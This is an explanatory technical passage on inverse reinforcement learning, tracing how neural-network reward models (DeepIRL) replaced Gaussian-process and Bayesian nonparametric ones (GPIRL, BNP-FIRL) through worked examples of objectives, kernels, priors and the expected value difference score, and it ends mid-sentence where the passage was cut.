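# How neural networks replaced Gaussian-process and nonparametric reward models in inverse reinforcement learning

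## What problem do both kinds of reward model solve, and how are they scored?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from an expert's demonstrated behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, which gives a number for how good each situation is, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. The usual motive for IRL, given in Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is that people can walk and drive without much trouble but find it hard to write down the reward function for doing so.

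Most early IRL methods assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of a few measured quantities. From 2011, the leading alternative was a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. After 2015, neural networks replaced it. The best-known Gaussian-process and neural-network methods make the same assumption about how the expert behaves, so comparing them mostly means comparing their reward models.

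### States, rewards and demonstrations

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function r, and usually a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) give the example of a robot that must reach a goal without falling down a stairwell. The state is the robot's location and heading, and the actions are moving forward or back and turning left or right. The reward is +1 at the goal, −1 in the stairwell and 0 elsewhere. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An optimal policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

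In IRL, the learner receives demonstrations instead of the reward r. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of the expert's states and actions. The learner also has a list of features for each state, such as the distance to the nearest stairwell.

Many rewards fit the same demonstrated paths. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated this as a key issue, and a current textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), still describes the problem as inherently ill-posed. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish several causes. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstrations. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. The demonstrations may also lack the information needed to tell two rewards apart. For example, if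 every recorded path starts right beside the goal, the paths look equally sensible whether a stairwell at the far end of the building has a reward of −1 or 0.

Some of these ambiguities are more serious than others. Gleave and Toyer point out that a wrong scale never changes the optimal policy, so for many purposes it doesn't matter. But a wrong reward in states the expert never visited can change the policy a great deal there, and there is no data from those states to reveal the error.

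### A model of a noisy expert

Real people also make mistakes, so a method that insists on perfectly optimal demonstrations may find that no sensible reward fits them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, faced this with GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Their maximum-entropy (MaxEnt) model assigns every path a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward:

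P(path) ∝ exp(total reward along the path)

Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path with one more unit of reward than another is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. The name comes from choosing the distribution over paths with the highest entropy among all those that match the expert's average features. This choice adds no further preference between paths.

Nobody can list every path in a large MDP, so the algorithms work state by state. Write Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a in state s, counting the immediate reward and the discounted value of whatever follows. Then:

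Q(s,a) = r(s) + γ · (expected V of the next state)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), with the sum over actions

P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The middle line is the "soft" Bellman backup, which replaces the ordinary backup's maximum over actions with a smoothed maximum, the log of summed exponentials. If the expert makes a single choice between a reward of 2 and a reward of 1, with nothing afterwards, V is log(e² + e¹) ≈ 2.31, and the expert takes the better option with probability exp(2 − 2.31), or about 73%. The modelled expert chooses almost at random when the rewards are close, and picks the better option more reliably as the gap grows. If both rewards are multiplied by ten, it picks the worse option about once in 22,000 choices.

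The log-likelihood of the demonstrations is then the sum of Q(s,a) − V(s) over every recorded step. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) uses this likelihood for its method, GPIRL. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) builds its neural-network method, DeepIRL, on the same expert model and soft recursion, so the two methods differ mainly in how they represent the reward r.

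The path formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. If outcomes are random, maximising the entropy of whole paths favours actions with uncertain (and possibly risky) results. Gleave and Toyer therefore recommend a "causal" version that counts only the randomness in the expert's choices, and the recursion above computes that version.

A noisy expert turns out to be more informative than a perfect one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain possible after unlimited data. A perfectly optimal expert leaves open every reward with the same optimal actions. A MaxEnt expert leaves open only two kinds of change:

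- potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step from s to s′, for any function Φ of the state
- moving reward between the possible next states of an action without altering the average

How often the expert makes a mistake shows how much reward the mistake loses. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the remaining ambiguity as a formula: for any value function V, exactly one reward yields both V and the observed policy. This assumes that the expert errs in the way the model describes, and Skalse and colleagues accept that people rarely do.

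Some methods do not use the MaxEnt model of the expert. In BNP-FIRL, introduced by Choi and Kim (2013) in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the expert picks actions with probability proportional to exp(η·Q*). Q* is the action's value if all later choices are optimal, and η sets how reliable the expert is. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. The MaxEnt model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based model splits the probability at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Comparing BNP-FIRL with GPIRL therefore changes both the expert model and the reward model.

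### Why the reward needs a model at all

The simplest approach would be to learn a separate reward for every state. Levine and colleagues note that one can do this by maximising the likelihood directly, but that the result is unlikely to have meaningful structure and would not carry over to a new environment. For example, a 32 × 32 grid has 1,024 states, and eight demonstrations of eight steps each visit at most 64 of them, so the learner has only indirect evidence about most of the grid. If someone rearranges the objects on the grid, a table of each cell's reward becomes useless because the cells no longer have the same surroundings.

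Features solve the second difficulty. A reward that depends on "distance to the nearest red object" rather than "row 5, column 7" applies to any grid with red objects. The older methods made the reward linear in the features, r = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …, with one learned weight θ per feature f.

Linear rewards fail when two conditions matter jointly. The standard example is objectworld, a grid scattered with coloured objects. Levine and colleagues used it in 2011, and *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues) still used it in October 2026. In its version, a cell is worth +1 if it lies within 3 cells of an object of the first colour and within 2 cells of an object of the second, −1 if only the first condition holds, and 0 otherwise.

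Let a be 1 when the first condition holds and 0 when it does not, and let b do the same for the second. A linear reward, c + w₁a + w₂b, cannot match the true values in all four cases. Cells where neither condition holds are worth 0, so c = 0. Cells with only a are worth −1, so w₁ = −1. Cells with only b are worth 0, so w₂ = 0. The model therefore predicts −1 for cells where both conditions hold, but their true value is +1.

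Adding the product a·b as a feature would fix this, since the true reward is exactly −a + 2ab. So a linear model is fine as long as somebody already knows which combinations matter. Levine and colleagues say they chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and they expect linear MaxEnt to do about as well as GPIRL when good features are available. On the taxi data, for example, the linear model of Ziebart and colleagues used 22 hand-built road features and predicted at least 90% of the route correctly on 53% of held-out trips, compared with 43% for a model that always chose the fastest route.

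When the reward is linear and each action has only one possible outcome, the log-likelihood has no false peaks where the optimiser can get stuck. A nonlinear reward generally removes that guarantee. It also removes the method's original justification, which was based on matching average features, although Gleave and Toyer say the method still seems to work well in practice.

### Priors, Gaussian processes and neural networks

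The demonstrations alone cannot determine the reward, so every method needs a way to prefer one candidate over another. In Bayesian terms, this preference is a prior, a probability distribution over rewards set before anyone looks at the demonstrations. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one gives the posterior, which takes the demonstrations into account. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the most probable reward under the posterior. It discards the posterior's spread, so it does not show whether other rewards were almost as probable.

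A Gaussian process (GP) is a prior over functions. Its kernel gives the correlation between the function's values at two inputs, which is typically close to 1 for states with similar features and falls towards 0 as the features diverge. Suppose a GP has a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, and the reward at one state is known to be 1. At a second state whose correlation with the first is 0.9, the GP predicts a reward of 0.9 with a variance of 0.19. If the correlation is only 0.1, it predicts 0.1 with a variance of 0.99, which is hardly better than having no data. Such models are called nonparametric because their complexity can grow with the data instead of being fixed in advance.

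A neural network passes the features through several layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear function between layers, and outputs the reward. With enough units in the middle layers, it can approximate very complicated functions, including ones like a·b above. Wulfmeier and colleagues describe their training as MAP estimation, with a penalty on large weights acting as the prior. The network outputs one number per state, with no variance.

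### Expected value difference and the transfer test

Many different rewards produce the same optimal behaviour, so comparing a learned reward with the true one number by number would be misleading. The standard score, expected value difference (EVD), compares behaviour instead. It is the true reward earned by the best possible policy minus the true reward earned by the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. If the first earns 10 and the second earns 7, the EVD is 3. Lower is better, and 0 means the two policies earn the same true reward.

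A learned reward exactly ten times too large also scores 0, because it has the same optimal policy. But it gives the demonstrations a lower likelihood than the true reward does. In the earlier choice between 2 and 1, for example, it predicts almost no mistakes from an expert who errs 27% of the time. Fitting the demonstrations is therefore different from scoring well on EVD, and a method can be better at one than the other.

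Raw EVD figures depend on the scale of the true reward, which can differ between papers, so only comparisons within one experiment mean much. For example, the penalty region of objectworld is worth −2 in Choi and Kim's version and −1 in the version of Rusu and colleagues.

A method that has merely memorised the training environment can also get a low EVD there. Levine and colleagues therefore scored each learned reward on four other random environments that supplied no demonstrations, and later work kept this transfer test. A cell-by-cell table might score 0 on its own grid and 8 on the next one, while a reward that depends on the right features would score near 0 on both. The test is milder than it sounds, because the transfer grids in objectworld have new object positions but the same rules of movement. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the transition probabilities change, and rewards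 may depend on the next state, even unlimited demonstrations can leave the reward essentially unconstrained wherever the change occurs.

EVD doesn't measure how good a model's uncertainty estimates are. Two models with identical reward estimates produce the same policy and get the same score, even if only one reports high uncertainty in unfamiliar states and the estimates there are badly wrong. GPIRL itself uses only the GP's mean when it predicts rewards in a new environment, so the published EVD comparisons between Gaussian processes and networks compare only point estimates. The GP's variance, arguably its main attraction, doesn't affect the scores.

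### The methods in order

DeepIRL appeared in July 2015 and DGP-IRL, the layered Gaussian process of Jin and colleagues, in December of the same year.

| Year | Method | Reward model | Expert model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Linear MaxEnt (Ziebart and colleagues) | Weighted sum of given features | MaxEnt |
| 2011 | GPIRL (Levine and colleagues) | Gaussian process over features | MaxEnt |
| 2013 | BNP-FIRL (Choi and Kim) | Weighted sum of learned "and" combinations of features | Action-based, using Q* |
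| 2015 | DeepIRL (Wulfmeier and colleagues) | Neural network | MaxEnt |
| 2015 | DGP-IRL (Jin and colleagues) | Gaussian processes stacked in layers | MaxEnt |

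## How do Gaussian-process and other nonparametric models learn a reward?

Gaussian-process regression normally learns from pairs of inputs and measured outputs. For example, it can predict the temperature between weather stations from the stations' locations and readings. IRL has no such pairs, because the demonstrations record the expert's actions but not the reward of any state. GPIRL, the 2011 method of Levine and colleagues, treats the rewards as unknowns and searches for the values that best explain the actions.

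### The GPIRL objective

The search covers the rewards u at a limited set of inputs, the inducing points, together with the parameters θ of the kernel. Each inducing point is a combination of feature values, such as "2 cells from the nearest red object and 7 from the nearest blue one", and u contains one reward per point. The algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Choose the inducing points and guess starting values for u and θ.
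2. Use the Gaussian process to fill in the reward r of every state from u and θ.
3. Run the soft Bellman recursion on r to get the log-likelihood of the demonstrations.
4. Add the log-probability of u and θ under the Gaussian-process prior.
5. Change u and θ in a direction that raises the total, and repeat from step 2 until the total stops rising.

With D for the demonstrations and X_u for the positions of the inducing points, the total is:

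log P(D, u, θ | X_u) = log P(D | r) + log P(u, θ | X_u)

The IRL log-likelihood, log P(D | r), measures how well the reward r explains the recorded actions. The GP log-likelihood, log P(u, θ | X_u), decides between rewards that explain them about equally well. Written out, it is:

−½ uᵀK_uu⁻¹u − ½ log|K_uu| − (n/2) log 2π + log P(θ)

K_uu is the matrix of kernel values for every pair of the n inducing points. Its determinant |K_uu| shrinks towards 0 as the points become more strongly correlated. The term with 2π is a constant, and log P(θ) is the log of the prior on the kernel's parameters.

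On their conference poster, Levine and colleagues label the term with u "penalizes poor fit" and the term with the determinant "penalizes complexity". The first term would measure fit to measured outputs in ordinary regression, but in GPIRL the outputs are guesses, so it measures whether the guessed rewards agree with the kernel's correlations.

Take two inducing points with a variance of 1 each, and leave out the constant and log P(θ). The GP log-likelihood is then:

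| Correlation between the points | Rewards 1 and 1 | Rewards 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30 | −9.17 |
| 0.1 | −0.90 | −1.11 |

The kernel that treats the points as nearly the same scores 1.2 higher if their rewards are equal but 8.1 lower if they are opposite. *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (Rasmussen, 2022) describes this balance as an automatic Occam's razor. GPIRL can resolve a conflict by changing either the kernel or the rewards, and the IRL log-likelihood determines which change is better.

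### Switching off an irrelevant feature

The kernel has one weight λ per feature, plus an overall variance β:

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σ λ_k (x_k − x′_k)²)

Suppose the features are the distances to the nearest red and the nearest green object, and only red matters to the expert. Cell A is 1 step from red and 2 from green, and cell B is 1 from red and 8 from green. With β = 1 and both weights at 0.5, the correlation between A and B is exp(−9), or about 0.0001. Evidence from the demonstrations about A's reward therefore has almost no effect on the estimate for B, although the two cells have the same true reward.

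If the weight on green falls to 0.005, the correlation between A and B rises to 0.91, and at a weight of 0 it is exactly 1. The correlation between A and C stays at 0.11 because A and C differ only in their distance to red, so the model can still give them different rewards.

Lowering the green weight does not reduce the IRL log-likelihood, since no recorded action depends on green objects. It raises the complexity term, because the inducing points become more correlated. Levine and colleagues also include a penalty of Σ log(λ_k + 1) in log P(θ) to encourage weights of zero. Raising a weight from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to this penalty, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds only 0.09, so a few large weights are penalized less than many small ones.

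The learned weights don't reliably rank what the expert cares about. According to *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis* (2017), such weights are an imperfect proxy for relevance and can lead to a poor choice of inputs. One problem is that the weights depend on the units of the inputs. Measuring a distance in tenths of a cell instead of whole cells multiplies its values by 10, so the same kernel needs a weight 100 times smaller.

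### From inducing points to every state

Given u, a Gaussian process doesn't yield a single reward for another state. It yields a normal distribution, with these means and covariances for all the states together:

mean: K_ru K_uu⁻¹ u

covariance: K_rr − K_ru K_uu⁻¹ K_ur

K_ru contains the kernel values between each state and each inducing point, K_ur is its transpose, and K_rr contains the kernel values between each pair of states. The exact objective would average the likelihood of the demonstrations over every reward function in this distribution. Jin and colleagues explain that this integral has no closed form because the likelihood depends on r through the whole soft Bellman recursion.

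Levine and colleagues therefore set the covariance to zero. The integral disappears and the reward becomes:

r = K_ru K_uu⁻¹ u

For example, suppose two inducing points have rewards of 1 and −1 and a correlation of 0.1 with each other. A third state has a correlation of 0.8 with the first point and 0.3 with the second. The formula gives it a reward of 0.56. The full Gaussian process would also give this reward a variance of 0.31, which GPIRL drops during training. A state unlike any inducing point gets a reward of about 0, the prior mean.

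The approximation comes from ordinary regression, where Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen (2005), in *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression*, call it the deterministic training conditional. It removes the variance only for the states used in training. Predictions for new states still have variance, which rises to the full prior variance far from the inducing points. Levine and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that the most probable reward in a new environment has the same form as this mean. That is a reasonable defence if one needs only a point estimate, but it doesn't help with estimating uncertainty.

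Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, write the same reward as a weighted sum of a state's similarities to the inducing points. In this form, GPIRL is a linear model with one feature per inducing point, except that it also learns the shape of those features through λ. The reward model is also easy to separate from the rest of the method. Levine and Koltun kept it for continuous robot control and replaced only the IRL likelihood with a local approximation that avoids solving the whole MDP.

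### Choosing the inducing points, and what they cost

Each step of the optimisation has to build K_uu and invert it, so making every state an inducing point, the simplest choice, is slow when there are many states. With d features and m inducing points, building K_uu takes time proportional to d·m² and inverting it takes time proportional to m³. On a 32 × 32 grid, m³ is about 1.1 billion if all 1,024 states are inducing points and about 262,000 if only 64 are.

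The number of states then affects only K_ru, whose construction time grows linearly with it. According to Jin and colleagues, this reduces the overall computation from n³ to nK² for n states and K inducing points, a factor of 256 in this example. The soft Bellman recursion adds to this, as it does in any method that computes the MaxEnt likelihood this way.

Levine and colleagues used all the states on the demonstrated paths as points and added random states until the set reached a chosen size. In principle, the number of points needed depends on the complexity of the reward, and two well-placed points are enough for a reward with two constant regions. Nobody knows beforehand where those regions are, so in practice the points have to cover the feature space reasonably well. Levine and Koltun also place their points on the example paths, since the examples are most informative there.

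This heuristic has two drawbacks. Experts tend to stay where rewards are high, and Oh notes in *Gaussian Process Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the learned reward is therefore inaccurate in low-reward regions. Adding random states lets the model represent a separate reward there but gives no evidence about what that reward is. More demonstrations also usually mean more visited states, and therefore more inducing points. Doubling the number of inducing points makes the inversion take about eight times as long.

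### Preventing the kernel from collapsing

Learning the outputs as well as the kernel creates a problem that ordinary regression doesn't have. If 64 inducing points are nearly uncorrelated and every reward in u is 0, reducing β from 1 to 0.01 raises the term −½ log|K_uu| by about 147, while the term containing u stays at 0.

A reward of 0 everywhere makes the modelled expert choose at random. With five actions, each recorded step then has a log-likelihood of −1.61, so the total over 64 steps is 103 lower than if every action were predicted perfectly. Dividing β by 100 adds 147 to the score, which outweighs this loss of at most 103, and dividing by 100 again adds another 147. Without a safeguard, the best-scoring reward therefore explains none of the expert's behaviour. In ordinary regression, shrinking β makes the fit term sharply worse because the measured outputs can't move to 0.

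A related failure occurs when λ weights approach 0. Inducing points that differ only in the features with those weights become identical to the kernel, and K_uu has no inverse. Levine and colleagues treat the position of each inducing point as slightly noisy, which multiplies the kernel between different points by exp(−σ² Σλ_k). They set 2σ² to 0.01, so if the weights sum to 1, two points that match on every relevant feature have a correlation of 0.995 instead of 1, and K_uu stays invertible.

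The noise doesn't stop β from shrinking, or all the weights from shrinking together. To prevent this, log P(θ) also includes the term −½ tr(K_uu⁻²), which is minus half the sum of the squared entries of K_uu⁻¹. Those entries become very large as inducing points become redundant or β approaches 0. For a single point, cutting β from 1 to 0.01 raises the complexity term by 2.3 but lowers the trace term by about 5,000.

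The prior is strong enough to affect ordinary kernels too. In the earlier table, its penalty would be 50 at a correlation of 0.9 and only 1 at 0.1, which reverses the preference for the simpler kernel when the two rewards are equal. The penalty falls with the square of β, so the simpler kernel is preferred again at β = 10.

The prior is also unusual because it depends on where the inducing points are. Levine and colleagues consider this legitimate because they fix the positions before the optimisation starts. But many of the positions come from the demonstrated paths, so the prior isn't fully independent of the data.

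### Rewards with sharp edges

The kernel above assumes that rewards change smoothly with the features, at the same rate everywhere. Objectworld's reward violates this assumption because it jumps at a distance of 3 cells and is constant on either side, as long as the other distances don't change. A kernel narrow enough to allow the jump makes rewards at distances of 4 and 10 cells nearly uncorrelated, while one wide enough to connect them smooths out the jump.

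Levine and colleagues' warped kernel first passes each feature through an S-shaped curve:

w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/ℓ))

Here m is the location of the edge and ℓ is its width. With m = 3 and ℓ = 0.2, distances of 2.8 and 3.2 become 0.27 and 0.73, while distances of 4 and 10 become 0.993 and practically 1. At a feature weight of 20, the correlation is about 0.12 between 2.8 and 3.2 and 0.9996 between 4 and 10. The ordinary kernel would need a weight of about 27 to match the first correlation, and its correlation between 4 and 10 would then be effectively zero.

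GPIRL learns m and ℓ for each feature together with the rest of the model. It also learns a parameter that increases the position noise in the flat parts of the curve, where different points would otherwise coincide. The reward can still vary in any way within the stretched region around m, so it doesn't have to follow the S-shape.

The warped kernel's extra flexibility makes the optimisation harder. Even with the ordinary kernel, learning the λ weights generally creates local optima where an optimiser can get stuck. With the warped kernel, it can also get stuck if ℓ becomes small before m has reached the right place, because moving m slightly then has almost no effect on the score. For example, with m = 6 and ℓ = 0.1, the derivative of w with respect to m at a distance of 4 is about −0.00000002, which is too small to guide m towards the correct value of 3. Levine and colleagues needed several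 random restarts to find a good optimum consistently with this kernel.

### A Gaussian prior with a perfect expert

GPIRL's use of the MaxEnt expert is a choice, and Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, started from a different one. In their simplest model, the expert always takes an optimal action and the learner knows the right action in every state. Optimality then amounts to a set of linear inequalities on the rewards. With a Gaussian prior on the rewards, finding the MAP estimate means minimising

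½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

subject to those inequalities, where μ and Σ are the prior's mean and covariance. This is a convex quadratic program, so it has no local optima to escape.

Unlike in MaxEnt, if the expert is assumed to make no mistakes, the demonstrations don't determine the scale of the reward. If the prior mean μ is zero, shrinking the reward towards 0 everywhere then always improves the objective, so μ has to be informative to prevent this.

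Qiao and Beling use a separate Gaussian process for the reward of each action to handle incomplete or noisy observations. They turn each observation into preferences, such as "left is better than right in this state", and the probability of a preference rises with the gap in value between the two actions. Their kernel has a single width for all features, so unlike GPIRL, their method can't ignore an irrelevant feature.

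### Building rewards from yes/no rules

BNP-FIRL, the 2013 method of Choi and Kim, keeps the reward linear and learns the features instead. A person first supplies a list of atomic features, which are yes/no statements such as "the nearest red object is less than 3 cells away". The method joins these into composite features with "and" and "not", and gives each composite a weight. If A means "within 3 cells of the first colour" and B means "within 2 cells of the second", Choi and Kim's version of the objectworld reward needs just two composites:

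r = 1 × (A and B) − 2 × (A and not B)

Nobody knows beforehand which composites will be useful or how many. A composite can include each atomic feature, include its negation or leave it out, so M atomic features allow up to 3^M composites. In Choi and Kim's setup, a 32 × 32 objectworld with four colours has 128 atomic features, which allow up to about 10^61 composites. The method needs a prior that gives higher probability to short lists of composites without fixing the number of composites in the list.

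Choi and Kim use the Indian buffet process, which Griffiths and Ghahramani (2011), in *The Indian Buffet Process*, describe as a distribution over sparse tables of zeros and ones with a fixed number of rows and no limit on columns. The name comes from an analogy with customers choosing dishes at a buffet. In Choi and Kim's model, the customers are atomic features and the dishes are composite features. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, with mean α. Customer i takes each existing dish with probability m/i, where m is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then adds a random number of new dishes, with mean α/i.

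Popular dishes therefore become more popular, and new ones become rarer. The expected number of dishes for M atomic features is α(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/M). When α = 1, this is about 5.4 for 128 atomic features and only 6.1 for 256.

On its own, this prior would produce very long rules. When α = 1, each atomic feature appears in one composite on average, so 128 atomic features spread over 5.4 composites make about two dozen conditions per rule. Choi and Kim add an on/off switch for each atomic feature, with a prior that favours "off". If 5% of the switches are on, about six atomic features remain, or roughly one per composite. Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich had described another solution, a version of the buffet process with a second parameter that separates the total number of features from the number per object. In Choi and Kim's model, a fair coin flip decides whether each condition in a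 rule is negated.

### Sampling the rules

This prior covers discrete rules, so there is no gradient to follow. BNP-FIRL instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which makes a long series of small random changes to a candidate reward. The acceptance rules ensure that, in the long run, the chain visits each candidate in proportion to its posterior probability. Each round has five kinds of update:

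1. Turn each atomic feature's switch on or off.
2. Negate a condition in a composite, or remove the negation.
3. Add an atomic feature to an existing composite, or take it out.
4. Propose new composites with random weights.
5. Propose a small random change to each composite's weight.

The method draws each new on/off value according to how well each option explains the demonstrations and how probable it is under the prior. Suppose a composite already contains two of 128 atomic features and the sampler considers adding another. The prior odds of adding it are 2 to 126, so the sampler is more likely than not to add the feature only if doing so makes the demonstrations more than 63 times as probable.

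The sampler always accepts a new composite or weight that raises the posterior probability, and sometimes accepts one that lowers it. A new weight that makes the candidate e² ≈ 7.4 times less probable still has a 13.5% chance of being accepted. This lets the chain leave a mediocre solution, although it may take a long time if the route to a better one passes through much worse rewards.

Updates that change the reward take a lot of computation because the method has to compute a new optimal Q* before it can evaluate the likelihood. With 128 atomic features and four composites, a round has up to 1,284 updates. Many of them involve atomic features that are switched off and so leave the reward unchanged, but each of the others requires solving the MDP again. GPIRL solves the MDP once per evaluation of its objective and gets a gradient for all its parameters.

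### One best reward or many samples

BNP-FIRL's sampling produces a distribution over candidate reward functions, which GPIRL doesn't. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, define the aim of Bayesian IRL as finding such a distribution. If 700 of 1,000 BNP-FIRL samples include the rule "A and not B", the estimated posterior probability of that rule is 70%. The samples can also show that two quite different rewards explain the behaviour about equally well.

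GPIRL returns only the most probable combination of u and θ. Its variance for a new state depends on the kernel and the distances to the inducing points, but not on how firmly the demonstrations determined the rewards at those points. Gaussian processes don't require such point estimates. Williams's *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes* lists MCMC over the kernel's parameters as an alternative to choosing one best setting, and in principle one could sample u as well.

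Choi and Kim estimate the reward by averaging it over the posterior samples, which minimises the expected squared error. The composites have no sensible average, since one sample may contain three rules and the next five, so to display the rules they pick the sample with the highest posterior probability.

BNP-FIRL's results are also much easier to interpret. GPIRL's weights show which features affect the reward, but not whether being close to a red object is good or bad, or whether that depends on a blue object nearby. Finding that out requires plotting the learned function. BNP-FIRL produces a short list of weighted rules, so a person can point to any rule they disagree with. The prior can also include existing knowledge, for example that every road segment has a negative reward.

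The readability of what BNP-FIRL learns depends on someone supplying suitable atomic features. GPIRL can take a raw distance and learn where the reward changes, but BNP-FIRL can only use thresholds in its list of atomic features. If the true boundary is at 3 cells and the only options are "less than 2" and "less than 5", no combination of them can represent it.

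## How does deep maximum-entropy IRL train a network, and what does it cost?

DeepIRL keeps GPIRL's model of the expert and replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network. The network takes a state's features and outputs the state's reward, so nobody has to choose a kernel or supply a list of yes/no rules. *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015), the first version of the DeepIRL paper, uses a very small network with two hidden layers of three units each. With two distances as inputs, the network has 25 weights, including a constant (bias) for each unit.

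Two hidden units are already enough for the objectworld reward. Let a and b again be 1 when a cell is close enough to the first and second colours, and let S(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the S-shaped curve that these units apply to their input. Then the function

r = −S(20a − 10) + 2·S(20a + 20b − 30)

is almost exactly −1 when only a holds, +1 when both hold and 0 otherwise. The unit with both a and b in it replaces the product a·b that a linear model lacks, and training can find it without anyone listing that combination in advance.

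### The training loop

Wulfmeier and colleagues train the network by repeating these steps:

1. Run the network on the features of every state to get the reward of every state.
2. Solve the MDP for those rewards with the soft Bellman recursion. This gives the modelled expert's probability of taking each action in each state.
3. Follow these probabilities forward from the start states to get the expected number of visits to each state.
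4. Subtract the expected visits from the average number of visits in the demonstrations.
5. Use the difference as the error signal for backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight affects a network's output, and adjust the weights.

Step 3 calculates expected state visits one time step at a time. Suppose every path starts at the same state, and the modelled expert moves to state A or state B with probability 0.5 each. It then moves to state D with probability 0.8 from A and 0.5 from B. The expected number of visits to D on that step is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. Adding up a state's expected visits over all time steps gives its expected count. Listing the paths would take far longer, since five actions over eight steps already allow 390,625 action sequences.

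### A choice between two branches

In a one-step example, an expert chooses between branches A and B and picks A three times in four. For now, the model has one free reward per branch, and both start at 0, so the modelled expert picks each branch half the time. The error signal is 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25 on A and 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 on B, so training raises the reward of A and lowers the reward of B.

With a step size of 1, training continues like this:

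| Step | r_A − r_B | Modelled probability of A | Signal on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | +0.13 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.68 | +0.07 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.71 | +0.04 |
| Limit | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0 |

The modelled probability of A is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), which equals 0.75 when r_A − r_B = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. At that point the signal is 0, so training stops. The demonstrations determine only the difference between the two rewards, so 1.10 and 0, 0.55 and −0.55, and 101.10 and 100 all fit equally well.

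If the expert always picks A, the modelled probability of A approaches 1, but no finite difference in reward makes it reach 1. The signal on A therefore stays positive, and the rewards keep moving apart.

### Where the error signal comes from

The visit difference is the gradient of the log-likelihood. Assume that each action has one possible outcome and that there is no discounting (Wulfmeier and colleagues also set γ to 1). For a path that visits state s n(s) times,

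log P(path) = Σ n(s)·r(s) − log Z

where the sum runs over states, and Z adds up exp(total reward) over every possible path. If r(s) rises slightly, the first term rises by n(s) times the change. The term log Z rises by the *expected* number of visits to s times the change, because each path contributes to Z in proportion to its probability. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient is:

∂L/∂r(s) = μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]

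Here μ_D(s) is the demonstrated count and E[μ(s)] is the expected count. If actions have random outcomes, randomness in the recorded paths adds noise to this difference, but the noise averages out over many demonstrations.

The weights θ affect the likelihood only through the rewards, so the chain rule gives:

∂L/∂θ = Σ (μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]) · ∂r(s)/∂θ

The first factor comes from the MDP and the second from ordinary backpropagation. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) still uses this gradient, but it discounts later steps and, because it minimises a loss, reverses the signs.

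For a linear reward, r(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …, the derivative of r(s) with respect to θ_k is the feature f_k(s). The gradient for θ_k is then the demonstrated total of feature k minus its expected total, which is the original MaxEnt rule of matching average features. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that a one-layer network, with a single linear output connected to every input and no bias, reproduces linear MaxEnt exactly.

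GPIRL's gradient contains the same visit difference, but for the rewards u at the inducing points, the second factor is K_ru K_uu⁻¹ instead of the network's derivative. If both models currently assign the same reward to every state, the demonstrations give them the same error signal, and the models differ only in how they spread it to other states.

Training a network with hidden layers can get stuck in a local optimum, so Wulfmeier and colleagues restart the optimisation from several random sets of weights. They choose the network's size by cross-validation, comparing how probable held-out demonstrations are under each candidate.

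### Weight decay as a prior

Like GPIRL, DeepIRL maximises the log-likelihood plus the log of a prior. The usual prior on a network's weights is a normal distribution centred on 0. It subtracts (λ/2)·Σθ² from the objective, so the full gradient for each weight θ becomes ∂L/∂θ − λθ, and the extra term pulls large weights back towards 0. (Wulfmeier and colleagues print this term as +λθ, which is the gradient of the penalty, so it has to be subtracted when maximising.)

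In the two-branch example, weight decay also settles what the demonstrations leave open. With one weight per branch and λ = 1, the best-scoring differences are:

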